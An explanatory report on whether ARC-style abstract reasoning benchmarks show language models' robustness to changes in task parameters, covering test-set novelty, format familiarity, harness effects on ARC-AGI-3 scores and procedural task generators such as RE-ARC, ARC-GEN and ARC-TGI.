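# Do Abstract Reasoning Benchmarks Show Whether Language Models Are Robust to Changes in Task Parameters?

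## What do abstract reasoning benchmarks ask, and what are a task's parameters?

An abstract reasoning benchmark is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Psychologists have used such puzzles in intelligence tests since the 1930s. AI researchers now use them to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. The best-known benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019. A model's ARC score is the share of puzzles it solves. The score doesn't show whether the model would still solve the same puzzles with other colours, larger grids or a different way of writing the grids down. Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds up on altered versions of a task.

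### One ARC task

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that now runs the benchmark, gives a very small example in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. The solver sees three pairs of two-by-two grids. In each pair, the input grid has one coloured cell, and the output grid has that colour in all four cells. The coloured cell is at the top left in the first pair and at the bottom left in the other two, and its colour is different in each pair. The solver then sees a test input with one cell of a fourth colour at the bottom right, and has to supply the output, which is four cells of that colour.

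The worked pairs are called demonstrations, and the transformation that turns every input into its output is called the rule. A task consists of demonstrations and test inputs. Most ARC tasks are much larger than this one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the benchmark, reports an average of 3.3 demonstrations per task, ten colours, and grids from one cell to thirty by thirty, with a median height of nine and width of ten. The rules draw on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, meaning assumptions that people seem to have from birth or soon after: objects hold together and persist, agents pursue goals, small quantities can be counted and compared, and shapes have symmetries and insides. No task needs language or facts about the world. A typical rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, slide one object until it touches another, or find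 the shape that occurs most often.

The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and then fills every cell. One wrong cell fails the test input, and if a task has several test inputs, the solver must get all of them right.

People see the grids as coloured squares, but a language model usually receives them as text, with each grid written as a matrix of digits from 0 to 9. The first input grid in the example above becomes a row "1 0" followed by a row "0 0", and its output becomes "1 1" twice. According to the guide, the match between digits and colours is arbitrary. An 8 is therefore not more than a 4 here, although a model trained on ordinary text has mostly seen the two used as quantities. Two cells that touch vertically in the picture are a row's length apart in the text sequence. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model receives the task in this form and returns an answer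 grid without running code or searching the web, and the foundation publishes the result of a single run, not an average over several.

Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, because a task may be slightly ambiguous and a solver may make a mistake entering the answer. The second version of the benchmark has the same format but harder tasks, and its official rules, in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, allow two attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@2 is the share that it solves in at least one of two. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@2 of 84%. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, report pass@1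 for both models and people, so their figures are not directly comparable with those on the ARC Prize leaderboard.

### Related puzzles

Letter-string analogies have the same structure, with the alphabet in place of the grid. Given that abc changes to abd, the solver has to say what ijk changes to. Most people read the change as "replace the last letter with its successor" and answer ijl.

Chollet partly modelled ARC on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each Raven's problem shows an array of figures with one missing. The figures change along the rows and columns according to some rule, and the solver picks the missing figure from a set of candidates. An ARC solver is given no candidates and must build the whole answer.

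ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC in the same grid format. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", and wrote ten tasks by hand for each, with three test inputs per task. That makes 160 tasks and 480 test inputs. (Beger and colleagues count every test input as a task of its own, and so speak of 480 tasks.)

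### Chollet's theory of intelligence

Chollet designed ARC around a definition of intelligence. He starts from the premise that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on unlimited data. He gives the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same of a chess program, which may be able to do nothing else.

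He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Take two systems that begin with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they did not know in advance. The more intelligent one, on this definition, is the one that ends up more skilled. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of a system is the average of these contributions over some stated range of tasks, weighted by how much one values each task and by how likely each course of training is.

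Chollet formally defines the terms using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Priors are the fraction of a solution's length that the untrained system already supplies, from zero if it contains nothing useful to one if it contains the whole solution. Experience is the total information, across training steps, that is both relevant to the task and new to the system, so repeating a lesson the system has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalization difficulty reflects how far the simplest program that fits the training cases falls short on later cases. If that program is good enough, the difficulty and the task's contribution are both zero. No general method exists for computing algorithmic complexity, and ARC does not try to calculate the formula. Instead, it controls the terms through its design. It specifies priors with an explicit list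 of core knowledge, limits experience to a handful of demonstrations, and uses test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

That last condition fits a program written for the competition better than a language model. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not be measured on it, but nobody has quantified how much of what a language model learned in training is relevant to coloured grids.

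The same paper describes degrees of generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible move does not generalize, because nothing in the game is new to it. Local generalization, which Chollet also calls robustness, is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, as when an image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization is the ability to handle situations the developers did not foresee within a wide field of activity, as a robot would need to do to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside living things. He said he aimed ARC at broad generalization.

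Not everyone accepts Chollet's theory of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply with nearly the same title as his paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is the whole. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle. Chollet conceded that nobody had yet established how well ARC scores predict performance at anything else. Researchers can still test robustness, such as whether a model stays accurate when a task's colours change, without accepting his definition.

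### The parameters of a task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) writes a task as f_w(x), where f is the task, x is the input and w is the set of conditions under which the solver works. Suppose f is addition and x is 27 + 62. If w is base 10, the answer is 89. If w is base 9, in which a column carries when it reaches nine, the answer is 100. In both bases the solver follows the same procedure, adding the columns from the right and carrying, and only the value at which a column carries changes.

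A parameter is any feature of a task that can vary while the solution method stays the same. Some parameters belong to the input x, such as the size of a grid or the numbers in a sum. Others belong to the conditions w, such as the number base or the code that links digits to colours. Ordinary test sets vary x, but Wu and colleagues varied w, partly because many of the inputs in a test set may already appear in the web text a model was trained on.

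Beger and colleagues discuss a ConceptARC task with the rule "remove the top and bottom objects". They expect a person who solves it to do equally well whatever the size, shape, colour, position or number of the objects. Five changes to the task illustrate the difference between testing robustness and testing something else.

| Change | Example | What varies in f_w(x) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
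| New instance | Other objects in other places, on a grid of the same size | x | Robustness |
| New colours or symbols | The digits 3 and 7 trade places throughout, or letters replace digits | x, or the encoding in w | Robustness |
| Larger grid | Thirty rows in place of ten, with more objects in the middle | x | Robustness |
| Changed convention | The prompt states that each line of digits is a column of the picture, so that top and bottom lie at the left and right ends of the lines | w | Robustness |
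| New rule | Remove the largest object | f | Learning of a new rule |

A model that fails after the rule changes has failed to learn the new rule, which is different from losing a rule it had. The other four changes keep the rule the same, but some are cleaner tests of robustness than others.

Colour is a parameter of the task "remove the top and bottom objects" because the rule does not mention colour. In "turn red objects blue", colour is part of the rule, so recolouring only the test grid would make the task impossible. Even a rule that does not mention colour may depend on one particular colour. Moskvichev and colleagues note that black marks the background in their tasks by human convention, so a variant that swaps black with red changes what counts as an object.

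A larger grid gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even when it has the right rule. If the model writes each cell correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it will complete a grid of the median ARC size correctly 91% of the time, but a 30-by-30 grid only 41% of the time. Exact-match scoring gives the model a zero whether it gets the rule wrong or miscopies a single cell.

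Changed conventions raise another difficulty when a task comes with demonstrations. If the worked pairs also follow the new convention, the solver can ignore the statement in the prompt and infer "remove the leftmost and rightmost objects", which amounts to learning a new rule. Arithmetic in base 9 avoids this because Wu and colleagues stated the base in words and gave no worked examples, so a model had to apply the convention to a procedure it already had.

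These changes also go beyond Chollet's local generalization, which covers new cases from a distribution the system knows well, such as a new instance of a familiar puzzle. A picture written out column by column may be quite unlike anything common in the training distribution (the range and frequency of the material a model learned from), but it counts here as a test of robustness because the method of solution is unchanged.

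### What ARC varies and what it holds fixed

In ARC, the rule changes with every task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 competition, describes each task as following a different underlying logic. To enforce this in the second version, reviewers manually compared candidate tasks side by side and treated two as redundant if a single program would probably solve both (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2026).

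An ARC score covers many rules but hardly varies the parameters of any one of them, because most tasks have only one test input. Moskvichev and colleagues found that nearly all of the 800 published tasks in the original set had one. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tested on people for the second version, 68% had one test input and 29% had two.

This follows from the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure how well a system picks up unfamiliar rules. Repeated variants of one rule would add little to that measurement, so the test items should cover different rules. The results still give some evidence of robustness. In the two-by-two task above, the test grid has a colour and a corner that no demonstration had, so a correct answer already goes slightly beyond the examples. But this tests only one small change, and the solver may have used a method that would fail on others.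 Moskvichev and colleagues give the example of an ARC task about counting, where a solver may get the single test input right by some other strategy that happens to work on that grid.

Two models could each score 60% on a hundred rules with one test input per rule. Model A would solve any variant of sixty rules and no variant of the other forty. Model B has a 60% chance of solving any variant of any rule, independent of its results on other variants. An ARC score cannot distinguish the two models. Five test inputs per rule would, because Model A would solve all five for sixty rules and Model B for about eight.

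Researchers have proposed several ways to fill the gap. In 2019, Chollet suggested that each task come with a generator of new inputs. A solver would keep answering until it was reliably correct, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) took ARC tasks that one competition program had already solved and tested the concepts behind them with new variations, including twelve for the concept of a boundary. The paper describes its results as only an illustration of the method because it used so few variations.

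ConceptARC grew out of that work and partly tests robustness to parameter changes. The three test inputs for each task vary the instance while the rule stays fixed, but the ten tasks in a concept group have different rules. In the group for sameness, one task keeps the objects that share a shape, another keeps the lines that share an orientation, and a third compares the two halves of a grid. Doing well across the group shows that a solver can learn several rules built on one idea. That is valuable evidence, and closer to what most people mean by understanding a concept, but it doesn't show whether the solver can still apply one rule when its parameters change.

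### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy from the original tasks to the changed variants, in percentage points. A model that solves 80% of the originals and 65% of the variants has a drop of 15 points. The drop should be reported with the original accuracy, because a model that falls from 20% to 5% has the same drop but has lost three quarters of its accuracy. The number of tasks also needs to be large enough for a precise estimate. With 100 tasks in each condition, and treating the two sets as independent samples, the standard error on a drop from 80% to 65% is about six points.

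Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, so the drop can miss instability. Models A and B both have an expected drop of zero, but they differ in the share of tasks they solve in all variants. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate mathematics problems with several randomized versions each, calls this share effective accuracy and subtracts it from the average accuracy over all versions to get a "reasoning gap". A gap of zero is not enough to show true reasoning, although the paper equates the two. A model that fails every version of every problem also has a gap of zero, and a model with a stable but memorized procedure could come close to it.

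The share solved in all variants has its own weakness, because it can fall but never rise as the experimenter adds variants. Two studies can therefore be compared on it only if they used the same number of variants. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) introduced the idea of such a gap, and on its mathematics problems, three regenerated sets were enough for the share to stabilize.

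Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark of common-sense questions, asks a model every question ten times and reports both the share of correct runs and the share of questions answered correctly in all ten. It gives the example of a model that scores 80% on the first measure and 50% on the second, a gap that arises without any change to the questions. An experiment on parameters therefore needs repeated runs of the unaltered task for comparison. If a model gets five out of five runs of the unaltered task right only half the time, then getting five out of five variants right half the time is no sign that the variants were harder for it.

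## How different are held-out tasks from the training data?

ARC Prize keeps the tasks behind its official scores secret. When it launched its verified scores programme, ARC Prize argued that a model tested on tasks it has never seen must be reasoning, because it cannot have memorized the examples. Secrecy stops a model from recalling an answer, but a secret task may still resemble thousands of tasks that the model practised on. Readers can't tell from the score how close the resemblance is.

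### What each test set protects against

Each version of ARC has public, semi-private and private tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks, so a system can score highly on them without being able to solve new ones. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

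The semi-private tasks guard against training on published tasks. ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models, which run on the companies' own servers, so it must send the companies the tasks. It requires each company to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, so it also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

The private tasks guard against leaks through those companies. ARC Prize reserves them for its competition and gives only a few trusted parties access.

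Even a private test set can leak information through its scores. According to Chollet and colleagues, four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and contestants received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team that changes its program and sees its score rise has learned a little about the hidden tasks. Over thousands of submissions, teams can end up fitting their programs to quirks of those 100 tasks without seeing them. For the *ARC Prize 2025* competition, the foundation switched the live leaderboard to semi-private tasks and scored entries on the private set only once, after submissions had closed.

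### Four degrees of novelty

Keeping test tasks secret addresses only some of the ways they can be new. The table again uses the rule "remove the top and bottom objects."

| Degree of novelty | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A task seen before | The same grids as in training | Nothing, if it remembers the answer |
| A new instance of a known rule | The same rule, with other objects in other places | How to apply the rule to this grid |
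| A new rule in a familiar format | "Remove the largest object", again shown through pairs of coloured grids | The rule |
| A new format | A game without instructions, which the player wins by removing the largest object | What the problem is, and then the rule |

If nothing leaks, a secret test set ensures that a model hasn't seen the test tasks before. A secret task could still have the same rule as a public one, and ARC Prize relies on its reviewers' check for redundant tasks to catch such cases. Secrecy and review together make it likely that each hidden task has a rule that appears nowhere else in the benchmark.

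Neither measure gives the held-out tasks a new format, and ARC Prize never intended one for the first two versions of its benchmark. It publishes training tasks so that test-takers can learn the format and the core knowledge the tasks rely on.

ARC tasks have more in common than their coloured squares. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of the claims made for ARC, describes a very specific problem structure in which the solver always has to find the simplest rule that transforms the inputs into the outputs, and every task has exactly one correct answer. It also notes that several tasks use logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which Chollet's list of core knowledge omits. A model trained on the public tasks can learn all of this before it is tested on the hidden ones.

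The line between a known rule and a new one is also less sharp than the table suggests, because most new rules combine familiar operations. The best programs in the 2020 competition mostly searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that 49% were solved by at least one entry. This kind of search may therefore have been enough for about half of the private tasks.

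### New rules in the same format

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to make such searches harder. Its tasks typically combine several rules. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Pairs of grids | Pairs of grids | Interactive games |
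| Public tasks | 800 | 120, plus a training set | 25 |
| Semi-private and private tasks | 100 each | 120 each | 55 each |
| Human results | 97% and 98% for two testers | 66% of attempted test inputs | At least two of ten testers finished each game |
| Early AI score | 20% (2020) | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| Later AI score | 88% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with added software, December 2025) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

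On ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, even though developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in that time. Chollet and colleagues credit the later gains to systems that adapt to each task while solving it. Some of these systems write out and compare long chains of reasoning, and others briefly retrain on the task's demonstrations. The best prize-eligible entry of 2024 scored 53.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model can reason before answering.

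The same model, at the same setting, scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same task format. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. This result does not isolate the effect of novelty, because the new tasks are also harder for people. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 paper gives an average human solving time of about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second, while Chollet and colleagues report 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for the second.

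ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. This means that each task was solved by at least two testers. Individual testers solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, so a model that scored 66% would be roughly level with the average tester.

Models soon closed much of the gap. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with a score of 37.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% when run in a program from the company Poetiq that makes the model check and revise its answers. Reasoning had improved, but the models had also had more time to become familiar with ARC.

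### Signs that models know the format

ARC Prize found a sign that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at greater length, was already familiar with ARC. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's display assigns to those digits. Assigning ARC's ten colours to the digits at random would get both right only once in 90 tries. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation concludes that ARC data must be well represented in what the model learned.

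This is good evidence that the model recognized the format, but it isn't evidence of contamination, which would mean that the test tasks or close copies of them were in the training data. ARC's colour code is public, and a model could have learned it from public tasks or from articles about the benchmark. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't solve a puzzle, but a model that recognizes an ARC task may be able to use what it has learned from similar ones.

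The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models have learned a great deal from tasks similar to the hidden ones. Its ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer could train a model this way. The developer asks a model to invent and solve new tasks in the ARC format, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the cycle. Checking takes little compute because an ARC answer is either exactly right or wrong, so the process can scale to millions of tasks. With enough tasks, the training data covers the range of possible rules so densely that the model needs little or no adaptation to solve a hidden task.

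A model trained this way may already know a rule that ARC's designers consider new, in which case the task tests it only on a new instance of that rule. ARC Prize's reviewers can compare the hidden tasks with one another and with the public ones, but not with tasks that a company has generated for its own use. The foundation believes such familiarity has helped models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but says it can't tell whether companies caused it deliberately or how many points it added.

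The competition's 2025 winner, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA called NVARC, trained a language model heavily on generated tasks. The model had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), which is small by current standards. The team also had it retrain itself on the demonstrations of each test task. It scored 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the semi-private ones at $0.81 per task. The result shows that a small specialized model can be competitive, but it doesn't separate the effect of the generated tasks from that of the retraining.

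Another entry, CompressARC, is a tiny network whose 76,000 parameters start at random values and are trained only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, so at least that share can be solved without training on any other task. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 4%, which is within the range that Chollet and colleagues regard as noise.

ARC-AGI-2's design may have made practice on public tasks more useful. The designers balanced its three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. This makes scores on the sets comparable, but practice on the public tasks prepares a model better for the hidden ones the more alike they are. The ARC-AGI-3 paper concludes that designers who want to test generalization will have to make their private tasks deliberately different from anything they publish.

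### Is practice on a format legitimate?

People prepare for exams by working through old papers, and we don't conclude from this that they can't do the subject. ARC Prize's human testers also had some preparation, since they completed a tutorial on the interface before the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and had a lifetime's experience of pictures, games and screens. A language model that receives the same puzzle as rows of digits arguably starts at a disadvantage, and training on public tasks may only make up for it. Chollet and colleagues describe the public training set as material for training models.

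Even after extensive training on synthetic tasks, NVARC's model failed three quarters of the private tasks.

The strongest objection is that a model may have trained on millions of puzzles, whereas a human tester sees only a tutorial and a session's worth. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that extra practice counts against the model. Practice is still legitimate on this view, but the score has to be interpreted together with the amount of practice behind it, which is unknown for commercial models.

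Training a model on coloured grids is fine if someone only needs it to solve coloured grids. It becomes a problem when people take the score as evidence that the model is robust on other kinds of tasks, which it may not have been trained on. Even within the grid format, models are less accurate on the original ARC tasks than on the rule families they were trained on.

### A new format: ARC-AGI-3

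The foundation changed the task format in ARC-AGI-3, where each task is a game on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to find out by trying what counts as winning and what the keys do. Each game has several levels. The first serves as a tutorial, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

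The private games were also designed to have limited overlap with the public ones in how they work. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the public games easier, but the foundation's testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak, and that gap is difficult to interpret without knowing which set is harder.

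Scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a strong human tester needs *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

for that level. A model that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the typical human number of moves. A model that finished every level just within that limit would therefore score about 4%, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model achieved nothing.

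The human baseline also needs careful interpretation. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These models could solve many puzzles in the older formats, so at the time the results looked like strong evidence that their skill did not extend to a new format.

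### What went wrong in spring 2026

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from spring 2026, examines 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to see how the models failed. Their official scores were 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the model's reasoning, and then checked the findings by hand.

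The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never worked out that it had to combine the two, turning the container and then dipping it to reproduce a target picture.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. Their reasoning referred to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, among others, and they used up moves testing controls that those games would have had. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When a format is new, familiarity with a similar one can plausibly mislead a model.

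A third kind of error was winning a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves even though it mistook clicking for a way to teleport its character. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The analysis does not report how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation relied on separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain itself.

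OpenAI later proposed another cause for errors like these. In July 2026, it examined its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%, and found the same kind of confusion. It attributed much of this to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest entries once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but without its earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again on every turn.

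OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in making its model look good, and it reported this test only for public games. But forgetting is a plausible explanation for the lower score, and it weakens ARC Prize's reading of the spring runs. A model that can't see its earlier reasoning may well fail to combine two discoveries or to carry a lesson into the next level, though forgetting less obviously explains why a model would mistake a game for Breakout.

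### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two harnesses test different things. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built. For Astra, this means that its hidden reasoning carries over from one move to the next and the software condenses long histories.

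The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, 62.7% from the highest ("max") and 99.9% from "high". A comparison at the same level separates the effect of the harness from that of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
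| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting makes a large difference to how well Astra does with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. This suggests that, with the Standard harness, Astra was spending much of its effort on recovering what it had already worked out. However, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

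The Provider Adapter supplies memory, and nothing in ARC Prize's description of it suggests that it contains hints about the games. Some other harnesses contain strategies for the games. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness. These harnesses helped only where their strategies fit the game, while Astra's score with the Provider Adapter was close to perfect across the whole semi-private set.

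Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter arguably puts Astra in a position closer to theirs. With it, Astra at max effort used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill as efficiently as people do, should manage under those conditions. The technology site TNW, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

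That is still a very large gain in under two months, and it makes any claim from spring 2026 that language models cannot cope with these games out of date. Astra's score may no longer be the best, since IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly model ranking, listed several newer models at the end of November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that ARC-AGI-3 is tightly limited in scope and format. Unlike much of the real world, each game has a definite goal and fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

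The format was also no longer new by September 2026. ARC Prize had released three of the games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026. In its ARC-AGI-3 paper, ARC Prize warns that developers could train models on many generated lookalike games, as they could with coloured grids. Its post on Astra gives no evidence about whether OpenAI did this. If it did, the hidden games tested Astra on new rules in a familiar format, as the hidden ARC-AGI-2 grids had tested earlier models.

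## Does accuracy hold when the rule stays and the grid changes?

Testing whether a model can still apply a rule when the grid changes requires many versions of the same task. Most ARC tasks have only one test input, and writing more by hand is slow, so researchers have built task generators, programs that produce thousands of versions of one task. Other experiments change only the digits that stand for colours. Models usually lose accuracy in these experiments, but how much they lose depends on what they were trained on. Some changed grids no longer have one clearly correct answer.

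### How a task generator works

A generator for the rule "remove the top and bottom objects" would first draw an input grid at random, choosing the grid's size and the number, shapes, colours and positions of the objects. It would then apply the rule, using fixed code with no randomness, to produce the output. Finally, it would combine several of these input-output pairs into a task and check the set for ambiguity. If the top and bottom objects happened to be the two smallest in every demonstration, a solver couldn't tell whether to remove the top and bottom objects or the smallest ones, so the generator would discard that set and draw another.

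Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-TGI*, built 461 generators with this three-step design. Their checks can also reject a test grid with a colour that no demonstration contains, or a task in which every output is a copy of its input. But programmers can only write checks for ambiguities they have thought of. When Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, reviewed another generator's output by hand, they found that 6.2% of the tasks had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations, and corrected them.

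*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) prints the full generator code for one ARC task. The input shows three pink rectangles, some with holes, on a 15-by-15 cyan grid. In the output, each rectangle has a green border and the holes are yellow. The generator gives each rectangle a height and width of two to seven cells, places the rectangles at random, and starts again if they overlap. It then cuts the holes and rejects any grid in which they cover fewer than six cells in total. Because the program sets the position of every rectangle and hole, it can draw the input and output together without solving the puzzle.

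### RE-ARC, ARC-GEN and ARC-TGI

Three collections of generators differ mainly in how far they let a task's parameters vary. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, introduced RE-ARC, which removes any limit that the rule doesn't seem to need. In the rectangle task, it varies the number of rectangles, the colours and the size of the grid. Hodel also wrote a verifier for each task, a program that works out the output from the input alone. RE-ARC keeps an example only if the generator and the verifier agree. Hodel wanted most people who had seen the original examples to be able to solve any new one within three guesses, but he does not guarantee this.

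Moffitt designed ARC-GEN to stay close to the original tasks. Each generator can reproduce all of its task's original pairs exactly, so it covers at least the cases in the benchmark. Google used ARC-GEN in a 2025 contest for the shortest programs that solve ARC tasks. Contestants could have stored the few published answers in their programs, so the organizers tested each entry on hundreds of new examples per task.

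ARC-TGI lets grids vary more than the originals do, but it generates each task as a whole, so it can check that the demonstrations together show what the solver needs to know.

| | RE-ARC | ARC-GEN | ARC-TGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tasks | All 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | The same 400 tasks | 215 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, 66 from ARC-AGI-2 and 180 from Mini-ARC, which has 5-by-5 grids |
| Output | Single input-output pairs | Single input-output pairs | Complete tasks |
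| Variation | As wide as the rule seems to allow | Close to the original examples | Wider than the originals, within limits set for each task |
| Main safeguard | A verifier recomputes every output | The generator reproduces the original pairs | Checks on the whole task, and people who inspect samples |

### When a wider grid leaves the rule open

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses the ARC-AGI-1 task a85d4709 to show how widening a task can change it. Each input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in every row. In the output, the whole row takes a colour that depends on where the grey cell was. For example, left might give red, middle yellow and right green.

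RE-ARC also produces wider versions of this task. It divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. That is one reasonable way to extend the rule, but there are others. In a row of nine cells, for example, the third cell might be grey.

| Rule inferred from the three-by-three grids | Colour of the row |
|---|---|
| Left third red, middle third yellow, right third green | Red |
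| First cell red, last cell green, anything between yellow | Yellow |
| First cell red, second cell yellow, third cell green | Green |

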